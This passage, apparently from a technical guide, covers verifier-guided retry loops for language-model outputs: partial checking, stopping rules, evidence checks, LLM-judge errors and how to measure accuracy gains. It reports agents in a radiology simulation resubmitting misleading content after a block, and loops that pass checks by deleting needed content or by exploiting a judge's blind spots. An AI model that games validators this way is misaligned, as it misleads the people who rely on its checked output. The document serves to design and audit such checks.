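A loop can also save attempts by checking parts of an output as the model writes them. Suppose a report has ten paragraphs, each of which passes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All ten pass only 11% of the time, so if the loop rejects whole reports, the model writes 93 paragraphs on average to produce a report that passes. If the loop retries each paragraph separately, the average is 12.5. Retrying paragraphs separately also favours reports with few citations less strongly, because one bad reference no longer causes the whole report to be rejected.

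Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that checking partial outputs can exponentially reduce the number of model calls. In their simplest case, a model writes *D* random zeros and ones, and only a string of all zeros is valid. Rejecting whole strings takes *D* × 2^*D* calls on average, while a perfect check after each digit reduces the average to 2*D*. For 20 digits, it falls from about 21 million calls to 40.

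Backtracking has also been tested. After each token, a small trained verifier estimates whether the text so far is correct. If the verifier classifies it as incorrect, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices and continues. The program may backtrack only a few times per output because the verifier also makes mistakes.

Botta and colleagues asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, to write test cases for a simple Python function. With up to four backtracks of four tokens each, 71.4% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling. Backtracking with random verifier scores reached 66.3%, so the gain came from the verifier's actual scores and not just from rewriting. The gain is modest compared with the variation between runs. On a synthetic bracket-closing task, backtracking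 reduced errors more clearly, from 240 to 179 in 10,000.

Checking partial output saves work, but it doesn't let a rule detect more kinds of error. Many useful rules, such as one that compares a total with its parts, need the whole output.

### Choosing when to stop

A team can set the retry limit from a pilot. It runs the loop with a generous limit, records the attempt on which each output passed, and labels a sample of passes from each attempt as right or wrong. It then allows only the attempts whose passes are right often enough to meet its threshold. Late attempts produce few passes, so the pilot has to be fairly large. With the mix of inputs in the first example, a pilot of 1,000 inputs would yield about 32 passes on the third attempt. If 32% of those were right, the uncertainty would be about 16 points either way, just small enough to show that the attempt falls short of a 50% threshold.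 The method also works for feedback retries, because it uses the outputs the loop accepts.

The threshold also depends on what happens to the failures. If each one has a net value *v*, the threshold rises from *c*/(1 + *c*) to (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*). For example, if a person resolves each failure correctly at a cost of half the value of a right output, *v* is 0.5 and, with *c* at 1, the threshold is 75%. Only 68% of the passes on the second attempt in the example are right, so that attempt is no longer worthwhile, and the loop should hand over to the person after the first.

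No single budget suits every system. Iyengar used small pilot runs on labelled examples to choose the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking in several settings, and came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

When many inputs share one budget, the order of attempts also matters. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, recommend trying every input once, removing those that pass, and repeating with the rest. The usual method, retrying each input until it passes, can use most of the budget on a few hard ones. With a small Llama model on GSM8K, one round solved 81% of the problems, while the usual method solved 34% with the same number of attempts. The advantage holds for any check that passes right outputs more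 often than wrong ones, but it is measured only by the number of right outputs delivered and does not penalize wrong ones. A team still needs to limit the number of rounds. Meir and colleagues suggest sending the remaining inputs to a larger model, which suits the first example, where nearly all the inputs left after two rounds are hard.

If the model learns from rejections, a fixed retry budget doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a check that is reliable on single outputs can accumulate false acceptances when a model adjusts to its results. The paper adapts statistical methods for testing many hypotheses in sequence, so that a loop can stop while keeping the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds even when attempts depend on one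 another, as they do in retries with feedback.

Some checks, such as a long test suite or an expert's review, cost more than generating the output. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies loops that use a cheap score to decide when to run such a check, and assumes that the check is always right. The best policy is to run the check whenever the output's chance of passing meets a fixed threshold, which is the cost of the check divided by the expected cost of starting again. If a review costs $20 and starting again would cost $100 on average, the loop should request a review only for outputs with at least a 20% chance of passing, and discard the others.

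## Adding checks that compare the output with evidence

A fixed rule can check a fact that a program can calculate or look up, such as a sum, a date, a database value or a word-for-word quotation. Such a rule tests only one relation between the output and the evidence, so a wrong output can still pass.

| Fact | Rule | Error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Net amount plus tax equals the total, within 0.5% | A total of 1,487 instead of 1,480 |
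| Date | The invoice date comes before the due date | 4 March read as 3 April, with payment due in May |
| Database value | The register lists the cited standard as in force | An outdated standard whose replacement is missing from the register |
| Quotation | The quoted words occur in the cited passage | A true quotation that covers only half the claim, or none of it |

### Getting the rules right

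The 0.5% tolerance comes from *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025), which used arithmetic rules to filter data extracted from invoices and receipts. Their program skips any equation with a missing value. That is sensible for a filter, but in a retry loop a model could pass the sum rule by leaving out the tax. The validator should therefore record "not checked" separately from "passed".

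Sum rules also reject correct outputs. After Hemmer and colleagues had corrected the labels by hand, 3.5% of the documents in one dataset and 4.5% in the other still broke a rule. Most often the program had confused decimal commas with periods, but some receipts were unreadable or had been added up wrongly. When the receipt is wrong, a model that has read it correctly can pass only by changing a figure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends distinguishing errors in the source from errors made by the system. A practical way to do this is to ask for one fresh reading of the page and send the document to a person if the figures are the same.

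A program that looks for a value on the page should also check its position, because the number 1,840 might appear there as a customer number rather than a total. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a check that searches near labels such as "Total:" and gives a lower score to a value found in the wrong role.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives an easily copied rule for checking quotations. The program first converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to their plain forms and collapses extra spaces. The quotation must then appear in the cited passage as one unbroken stretch of at least two words and eight characters. A separate rule for numerical comparisons requires a quoted value and a time period for each figure, and the time periods must match. This stops a model from comparing one company's revenue in 2024 with another's in 2025.

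### True quotations that leave part of a claim unsupported

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many unsupported claims a quotation rule misses. Fourteen models answered 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model judged whether they supported the whole claim. The table gives percentages of all claims for five of the models.

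| Model | Has a verified quotation | Quotations support the whole claim | Supported after a search of the same guideline sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The quotation rule separates Haiku from the other models but can't distinguish GPT-5.4 from Opus 5, even though GPT-5.4 fully supported twice as many of its claims. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave the dose and purpose without the starting week.

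When a model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, it found the missing evidence for most of the partly supported claims. If a validator rejects such a claim, the model that wrote it should therefore be asked for a second quotation before it is asked for a different claim. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be clinically wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date.

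### Twenty-one detectors for clinical manuscripts

Rules can check much more than sums and quotations. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes a toolkit with 21 deterministic detectors for medical papers written with a language model. Some compare numbers in the text with the source tables, or check that the counts of patients excluded at each stage add up. Others look up references, check whether the paper follows reporting guidelines, or inspect the analysis code. If a detector fires, the system halts before the next step.

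To test the detectors, the researchers planted 27 defects, one at a time, in copies of clean files. They also tested a language model on the same defects, giving it a single general prompt to review the paper.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Caught by detectors | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and patient counts | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions beyond the study design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
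| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style and analysis code | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 11 |

The detectors raised no false alarms on the clean copies. But more than half the defects were style or code problems, such as overused dashes, that a general reviewer has little reason to report. Some of the others were in scripts or bibliography files that the model didn't receive. Without the style and code defects, the score is 13 to 9.

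The researchers planted defects that each detector was built to find, so the perfect score shows that the detectors work as designed, but not what share of natural errors they would catch. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a regression-style suite, which checks whether known failures still trigger an alarm. They also created the 27 defects with only 17 small programs, applying some of them to several manuscripts. They did not run two tests that needed a live lookup, one for an invented identifier and one for a wrong author list, which are among the errors that language models make most often.

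Evidence on natural errors is limited. While the toolkit was producing three demonstration papers from public data, its detectors flagged an inconsistent number of decimals, a file path that would work on only one computer, and a claim about prognosis in a study that had measured each person once. They also raised a false alarm because one rule required a table to be organized by exposure, and the paper's table was organized by outcome. The lead author, who developed the toolkit, decided which alarms were real.

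A rule that checks numbers should allow for rounded and derived values. Of 136 numerical statements in the same papers, 74 matched a value in the analysis tables exactly, 48 were rounded or derived from one, and 14 had no match. A rule that required exact matches would have rejected 62 statements, including the 48 that had a legitimate source. An exact match shows only that the text agrees with the table, and if the analysis is wrong, both will be wrong. As Nam and colleagues say, a clean gate means that a specific mechanical failure did not occur.

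### Rules and a model checker in radiology records

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model-based check adds to rules. Six models worked as agents in a simulated hospital system, where they recorded findings, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up appointments. The researchers wrote 48 scenarios and made a second version of 43 of them, in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

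Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three conditions, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The first condition had only basic access controls. The second added 11 rules. Among other things, these checked that each cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination, and that the record documented any event the agent claimed. The third added a checker based on Gemma-4-31B, which read the sources and looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates, omissions and contradictions. A separate program scored the results against answers that three radiologists had agreed on.

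| | Access controls only | With rules | With rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Same, ordinary records | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Same, with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Actions blocked | none | 196 | 595 |
| Blocked actions that contained an error | – | 71 (36%) | 191 (32%) |

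The rules lowered the rate of serious errors by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5. Adding the model-based checker lowered it by another 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.3. These are averages over six agents, and the study was too small to measure the effect on each agent. No condition used the checker alone, so the study shows what the checker adds to the rules but not which of the two works better.

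About two thirds of the blocks were false alarms. In the rules condition, 63 of the 125 false alarms came from a single rule, which rejected any status that had no defined check. Rewriting that rule could have removed all 63, which is a good reason to count false alarms separately for each rule.

After each block, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice. In one episode, GLM-5.3 tried to add a finding from the previous day's X-ray to the summary of a new scan. A rule blocked this because the finding came from another examination's report, and the agent removed it. But of 170 episodes with a justified block, 41 still ended with a serious error. Some agents deleted only the status cited in the message and resubmitted the misleading content. In another episode, four unnecessary blocks led MiniMax M3 to ask for clarification and never save its summary. That episode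 counted as free of serious errors, so teams should read the error rate alongside the share of completed tasks.

Misleading documents remained a problem because a false statement can be supported by the source it cites. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of episodes, whether or not they then made a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these episodes cited it. A check that compares a statement only with its cited source would pass many of these, so the program also has to look for other documents that disagree. The checker could do this but still missed errors. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, did not reduce errors further for the two agents tested.

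The scenarios were synthetic, so the error rates may differ in a real hospital, but the pattern probably holds more generally. Rules confirmed where a statement came from, the checker caught some statements that went beyond their sources, and neither reliably detected when a source was wrong.

### What language-model judges accept and reject

A language-model judge, such as the checker in the radiology study, can assess things that no simple rule can, such as whether a passage supports a conclusion. But its verdict is also a model's prediction, so the judge sometimes wrongly passes or rejects an output.

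*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. The studies mostly concern checks used as rewards in training, which usually had a reference answer that a production loop lacks. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, since a rule may fail to match equal answers such as 1/2 and 0.5. A model-based checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In the notation of the earlier section, its *a* is 0.84 and its *b* is 0.34. If a model is right 70% of the time, 85% of the answers that pass this model-based checker are right.

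Both rules and judges can err in either direction, accepting wrong outputs or rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a small scoring model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Code tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected correct programs. The direction of the error depends on what the check tests and who built it, so a team has to measure its own judge on its own outputs.

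A judge's error rates, like those of the program tests described earlier, depend on which model writes the outputs. In one of the reviewed studies, the share of wrong outputs that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the writing model improved. Iyengar found that judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Another study estimated that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Features of an output unrelated to its correctness can also sway judges.

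A judge's input can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges with and without the source text. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

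In one of their examples, an answer said that the supplied passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it pointed to a price range in the first passage.

The judge may not need the whole source. In one experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% kept 98% of its ability to find errors. The judge also doesn't have to be a large model. In answers based on supplied passages, a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the small model did little better than guessing. As the section on citations described, similar models also failed to detect facts remembered from training, so they are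 a supplement to simple comparisons of numbers and names.

Extra evidence can also mislead a judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. In 24 cases, they deleted the replacement from a register, so a lookup would wrongly show the old standard as current. Each judge had the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

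| Judge | With the two texts only | With the incomplete register as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges mostly repeated the register's mistake instead of catching it. Changing the entry to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. After a warning that the register was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had started missing, but false alarms about standards still in force also returned. If a judge is meant to catch what a lookup misses, it should reach its verdict before it receives the lookup's result.

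### How a loop selects for its judge's mistakes

A judge used once at the end misses some errors, and using it in a retry loop also selects for those errors. Suppose 1,000 first drafts include 700 that are right, 200 with a wrong figure and 100 that leave out an important condition. The judge catches every wrong figure but no missing conditions. With blind retries on equally difficult inputs, 87.5% of the accepted drafts will be right, up from 70% of the first drafts, so the judge is useful. But missing conditions will make up all the remaining errors, up from a third, and running the judge again on the accepted drafts would not catch them.

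Feedback can make this worse. Suppose the model responds to 50 of the 200 complaints by deleting the whole passage, including a condition readers need, and corrects the passage in the other 150 cases. The loop then accepts 850 right drafts and 150 with missing conditions, and the judge approves all of them.

Experiments with best-of-*n* selection show the same effect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had a judge with 8 billion parameters choose among 16 programs. The judge approved its choices 37.8 percentage points more often than they passed hidden tests. Making the judge write its own solution before comparing it with the candidate reduced the gap to 22.7 points. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the same method cut the share of wrong answers that the judge passed from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method is limited by how well the judge can do the task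 itself, and it suits problems with one answer better than long reports.

In open-ended work, it may be unclear whose errors are being selected. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a production loop that writes exam questions to satisfy one judge. Independent judges agreed with that judge's accept-or-reject decisions only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.13), and they agreed with one another no better. The loop's acceptance rate therefore reflects that one judge's decisions and is a weak guide to the quality of the questions.

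A judge that lacks the relevant material can lower quality when a model acts on its comments. Kumar and colleagues tested this on tasks with explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and used a program to check the results. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. After revisions based on comments from a judge that had not received the instructions, they met 70%. Telling the model to revise without comments gave 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures gave 90%.

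Repeated rewriting can make an output worse even without bad comments. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turn pictures of tables into code and revise each one seven times after comments from a judge. Similarity to the correct version fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on financial tables and hardly changed on a second dataset. The fall was the same size when Kim removed the judge's comments and asked only for improvements, so the repeated rewriting probably caused it. Some revisions were better than the first attempt, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them. Keeping the version it scored highest for each financial table gave a worse result than keeping the first.

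### A working order

These results suggest starting with checks that are repeatable and need little compute, and using a judge only for what remains. For example, a draft might say, "In 2025, Northern's revenue was $4.2 million, 12% more than Southern's, because of its new plant," and cite both companies' annual reports.

1. **Repair the form with code.** A program removes code fences, standardizes numbers and dates, and fills in the citation details from its list of opened pages.
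2. **Run calculations and lookups.** Southern's revenue was $3.75 million, and 4.2 divided by 3.75 is 1.12, so the percentage is right. A register shows whether either company has published a corrected report. Each check returns "passed", "failed" or "not checked", and a failed lookup caused by a network error counts as "not checked".
3. **Compare each claim with its source.** The program first confirms that both revenue figures appear in the cited passages, next to the right label and year. A judge then reads the sentence and the passages, with a prompt like the one for legal citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which warns against mistaking a shared topic for support. Neither report mentions the plant as a cause, so the judge should reject that clause. The loop can ask the model to delete it or find evidence, and then has to run steps 2 and 3 again on the new sentence.
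4. **Send the remainder to people.** This includes sources that contradict each other, lookups that returned nothing, and outputs that fail the same check twice with the same values. If a newspaper reports that Northern overstated its revenue, another retry won't settle who is right.
5. **Keep one check outside the loop.** Someone compares a sample of accepted outputs with the evidence, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The result never goes back to the model as feedback and never decides which output the loop accepts.

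A second language model that reads the same passages as the judge may well miss the same omissions, so a person or a program with separate evidence is a better choice for the outside check. The check also has to stay separate from prompt tuning. If the team keeps adjusting its prompts until the outside score improves, it has started to select for that check's mistakes too, and will need a fresh sample to find out how accurate the outputs are.

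## Measuring whether the loop raised accuracy

To find out whether retrying improved the content, a team has to label the first attempts and the delivered outputs for the same inputs, then compare the labels. The result depends on what the team counts and which total it divides by.

### One thousand inputs before and after retrying

Suppose a loop processes 1,000 documents. On the first attempt, 800 outputs are valid, and 640 of these are correct. Of the 200 invalid outputs, 90 have the correct content but contain formatting errors, such as a code fence or a missing bracket. Retries produce valid outputs for 190 of these 200 documents, and 95 of those outputs are correct. The outputs for the other 10 documents never pass and have no correct content.

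| Measure | First attempts | Delivered | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, per input | 80.0% | 99.0% | How often can the next program read the output? |
| Right content, per input | 73.0% | 73.5% | How often does the model find the right answer? |
| Right, among valid outputs | 80.0% | 74.2% | How far can a user trust an output that passed? |
| Right and valid, per input | 64.0% | 73.5% | How often does the next program get a right record? |
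| Wrong but valid, per input | 16.0% | 25.5% | How often does it get a wrong one? |

Validity rises by 19 points because 190 more outputs pass. Right content rises by only half a point, from 730 outputs to 735, because 90 of the retried outputs already had the right content. Accuracy among valid outputs falls because only half of the retried outputs are right, compared with 80% of those that were already valid. All three figures are correct, but reporting only one can make the loop look excellent, useless or harmful, depending on which is chosen.

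Benchmarks often report the fourth row as accuracy. *OMNISTRUCT* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts any answer that a program can't parse as wrong, whatever its content. By that rule, the loop in the example gains 9.5 points. As in the comparisons of constrained decoding, the gain includes answers the model had already found.

The scoring by Singh and colleagues has the same effect. On 115 meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%, while validity rose from 86.0% to 95.6%. Dividing value accuracy by validity gives roughly 27.6% before and 28.2% after, so nearly all of the gain came from outputs that no longer scored zero for being invalid.

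Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found the same effect when models reviewed their own answers without a validator. After review, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 14.5 points. Only 0.8 points came from questions where a program could read an answer both before and after the review. Most of the rest came from questions where the program had found no answer in the first response. Some of those gains could have been real, so the researchers had the model end each stored response with an option letter. With every answer readable, the gain was 5.3 points, which means almost two thirds of the apparent improvement came from format.

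### Which versions to compare

Comparing the loop's final outputs only with first attempts mixes the effects of repairing the wrapper, making extra calls to the model, and using the validator to select which outputs to retry. Running several versions of the loop on the same inputs separates these effects.

| Version | What the loop's advantage over it measures |
|---|---|
| First attempts, untouched | Everything the loop changes, including format |
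| First attempts, with wrappers repaired by code | What retrying adds beyond tidying |
| The same number of calls, without the validator | What the validator adds beyond extra calls |
| Blind retries with the same validator | What the error message adds |

The code-only version can account for much of a loop's apparent benefit. In Verma's study of feedback loops, 75.7% of first attempts passed validation, and 85.8% would have passed if a program had removed faults that affected only the wrapper. The program must not change the content, which a team can check by scoring the content before and after. When Ray had a program repackage a model's calendar entries, 91.5% were right both before and after. In the example, code that repaired every broken wrapper would deliver 730 right records and 270 wrong ones, compared with the loop's 735 and 255.

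If the loop made 260 extra calls, the version without the validator should also make 260, on inputs picked at random, and ask the model in each call to check its answer against the document. Choosing the inputs that failed validation would make this version depend on the validator. The program then repairs the wrappers in every version so that their outputs can differ only in content.

Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from simply trying again. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had several models look for flaws in reasoning, and retried the flagged answers. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but the paper notes that this includes any general benefit of a second attempt, because the experiment had no blind retries. The study's narrower comparison of two kinds of feedback is more informative. On 877 flagged answers, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 71.2% when the model was told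 only where the flaws were, and to 76.2% with fuller comments.

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, ran more of the necessary comparisons. A small Qwen model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm and got up to five retries on each of 252 failures. Blind retries succeeded in 68.3% of cases, and retries with feedback matched to the failure succeeded in 85.3%. Feedback meant for a different kind of failure reached 86.1%, as did one fixed set of instructions for each task. The gain over blind retries apparently came from general advice about the task, which a developer could have put in the first prompt, and not from diagnosing the failure.

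Versions with equal numbers of calls can differ greatly in token use, because a feedback retry includes earlier attempts in the prompt. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, had Qwen3.6-27B write mathematical proofs for a proof checker. A repair attempt used about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With 64 attempts each, repair solved 44.5% of the problems and fresh attempts solved 62.8%. With a budget of 200,000 tokens each, repair trailed by 25.9 points. The test had only 11 problems, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the results don't support repair as the better use of tokens.

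The baseline should also run more than once. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), which tests models that operate software through its screens, validation feedback raised one model's average score by 1.5 to 4.4 points, depending on how many screenshots the model received. The averages from three evaluations without feedback ranged from 70.5 to 83.0, so a gain of 1.5 points could easily be noise.

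### Keeping and labelling every attempt

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) recommends separately logging what the provider returned, what the schema accepted, and what the scorer or reviewer decided. The raw text matters most, because a log that keeps only repaired or accepted outputs can't show what the first attempt contained. Failed calls stay in the total, so crashing on hard inputs can't raise a version's score.

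The log should also record the reason for each failure. Shapiro and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini through six Python set-ups, three times per input. One set-up, which called the provider's software directly, produced valid outputs exactly a third of the time on three of the five tasks. In a smaller test, all of its outputs had been valid. Two of the three runs seem to have failed for some technical reason. If so, neither the model nor the schema caused the low figure. The paper's ranking of the set-ups is therefore hard to trust, though its measurement plan is sound.

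Before anyone labels the content, a program should put every output into the same plain layout, shuffle them, and hide the verdict and the attempt number. Someone who knows that an output failed will look harder for mistakes in it. Verma's study gives some idea of the size of this effect, although it labelled types of format failure, not content. The human labeller agreed with the classifier in 97.2% of 144 cases when the screen displayed the classifier's label, and in 69.0% of 100 new cases when the label was hidden. Part of the drop has another cause, since 18 of the 31 disagreements involved slightly overlong text, which is hard to notice by eye.

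If a retry leaves the content unchanged, both versions should share one label. Otherwise, a labeller who judges the same answer differently the second time will record an improvement or a loss that didn't happen.

### Counting fixes and breaks separately

The gain of five correct outputs in the example could mean that retries corrected five wrong answers and damaged none, or that they corrected 25 and damaged 20. In the second case, the team might keep most of the benefit by preventing edits to fields that the validator hadn't flagged.

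*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports how many of Claude Sonnet's translations into formal logic each repair method fixed and how many it broke, compared with the first attempts. Repairs guided by a deterministic diagnosis fixed 253 translations and broke 30, while repairs guided by a language model's diagnosis fixed 127 and broke 201. The net loss of 74 alone would not show that the second method could correct errors.

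For a record with many fields, the team should count corrections and new errors field by field, because one retry can correct a date and make a name wrong. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) does this for answers to financial questions. It lists the facts that each answer must state, then measures the share of missing facts that a repair recovers and the share of correct facts that it loses.

### How much an audit of 200 outputs can show

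Suppose a team labels 200 delivered outputs, picked at random, and finds 30 errors. The estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10.7% to 20.6%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when the sample is small or errors are rare:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 30/200 = 0.15    n = 200    z = 1.96
```

The audit therefore can't distinguish a loop with an error rate of about 11% from one with an error rate of 20%. It can rule out a rate of 2% or 40%, which may be all the team needs to decide whether people should review the outputs.

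Detecting a small improvement takes far more data, but using the same inputs for both versions helps. In the example, the 800 outputs that passed on the first attempt are the same before and after, so only the other 200 can change the result. If retries fixed 25 of them and broke 20, the gain is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.8. At those rates, the team would need about 14,000 inputs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small, but would have to label only the roughly 2,800 that were retried.

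A random sample also contains few retried outputs, only about 38 of 200 deliveries in the example. The team can instead label 100 outputs that passed on the first attempt and 100 that passed later, then weight each group's accuracy by its share of all deliveries. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second are right, the weighted accuracy is 74.2%. The team also learns how accurate the retried outputs are.

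These calculations treat each input as one observation. Shapiro and colleagues have 5,400 outputs from only 300 distinct inputs, so they base their intervals on the inputs. Treating repeated runs as independent would make the intervals too narrow. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that mixed models, a statistical method that can account for such repetition, often measure the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely than current techniques.

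### Why the loop's own check can't measure its success

Rerunning the validator on outputs it has passed would give a score of 100% whether the content was right or wrong. Scores from a judge inside the loop are also inflated, though to a lesser extent.

*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) measured this kind of inflation. A search produced many versions of a program that helps a model answer questions about videos, and kept the version that scored best on a set of validation questions. The winners averaged 70.2% on those questions and 66.5% on questions not used to choose them. Hand-written programs, which were not selected by a search, scored about the same on both sets. When the search received more detail about its failures, the winners' validation score rose to 71.1% and their score on the other questions fell to 65.7%, though that change is small enough to be chance. According to the theory in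 *VERSE* (2026), a check can overstate the quality of the chosen result by more when the feedback reveals more about that check.

Measuring accuracy therefore requires evidence the loop never used, such as human labels or, for programs, the extended tests described in an earlier section.

### Answer keys that miss acceptable variants

Comparing outputs with an answer key takes less work than labelling them by hand, but a strict key counts some right answers as wrong. Chen and colleagues regraded mathematics answers from three models, using software that recognizes equivalent expressions. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, regrading changed the marks on 92 of 326 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The effect of self-review on content stayed at 0.6 points, because the strict grader had marked as many right answers wrong before the review as after it.

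The errors don't cancel when the loop changes how answers are written. Suppose the key gives a date as 2026-03-04 and the validator requires the same notation. A first attempt that gives "4 March 2026" fails both checks. The retry changes only the notation, but the answer is scored as having gone from wrong to right. If all 90 of the right answers in broken wrappers were initially marked wrong for this reason, right content would seem to rise from 64.0% to 73.5%. The loop can also seem to make right answers wrong. If an error message about length leads the model to shorten "United States" to "US", and the key contains only the long form, the answer will be scored as having gone from right to wrong.

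A person should therefore review the answers that differ from the key, without knowing which version produced each one. The reviewer adds acceptable variants to the key, and the program rescores every version. Keys also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their text records still had an error after people and a model had reviewed them, several times the half-point gain in the example.

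### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. For a retry loop, a useful report gives these figures for first attempts, delivered outputs and each comparison version:

- validity, with failures of the service counted separately from failures of format
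- accuracy, both per input and among valid outputs, with intervals
- the wrong-but-valid rate
- missing answers, divided into those that were correct and those where the document had the value
- accuracy by attempt number, which in the example is 80% for the first attempt and 50% for later ones
- fixes and breaks among the retried inputs
- calls and tokens per input
- changes in length, number of citations and hedging.

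An evaluation should report the number of model calls, because retries can add many calls without improving the results. In a test by Shapiro and colleagues on 25 inputs, allowing retries in one set-up raised the average from 1.0 to 2.2 calls per input, but validity stayed at 60% and the quality score didn't change.

Counting the claims, words and citations in the first draft and the retry shows whether the loop raised accuracy by removing content. Suppose a first draft makes ten claims, eight of them correct, and the retry deletes two wrong claims and two correct ones. Accuracy per claim rises from 80% to 100%, but the reader gets six correct claims instead of eight.

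Hedging is harder to measure. A retry can shorten "may reduce pain in some adults" to "reduces pain". To catch such changes, a program can count words such as "may", "some" and "about" before and after the retry, and a person can then read the pairs of outputs in which the count changed most.
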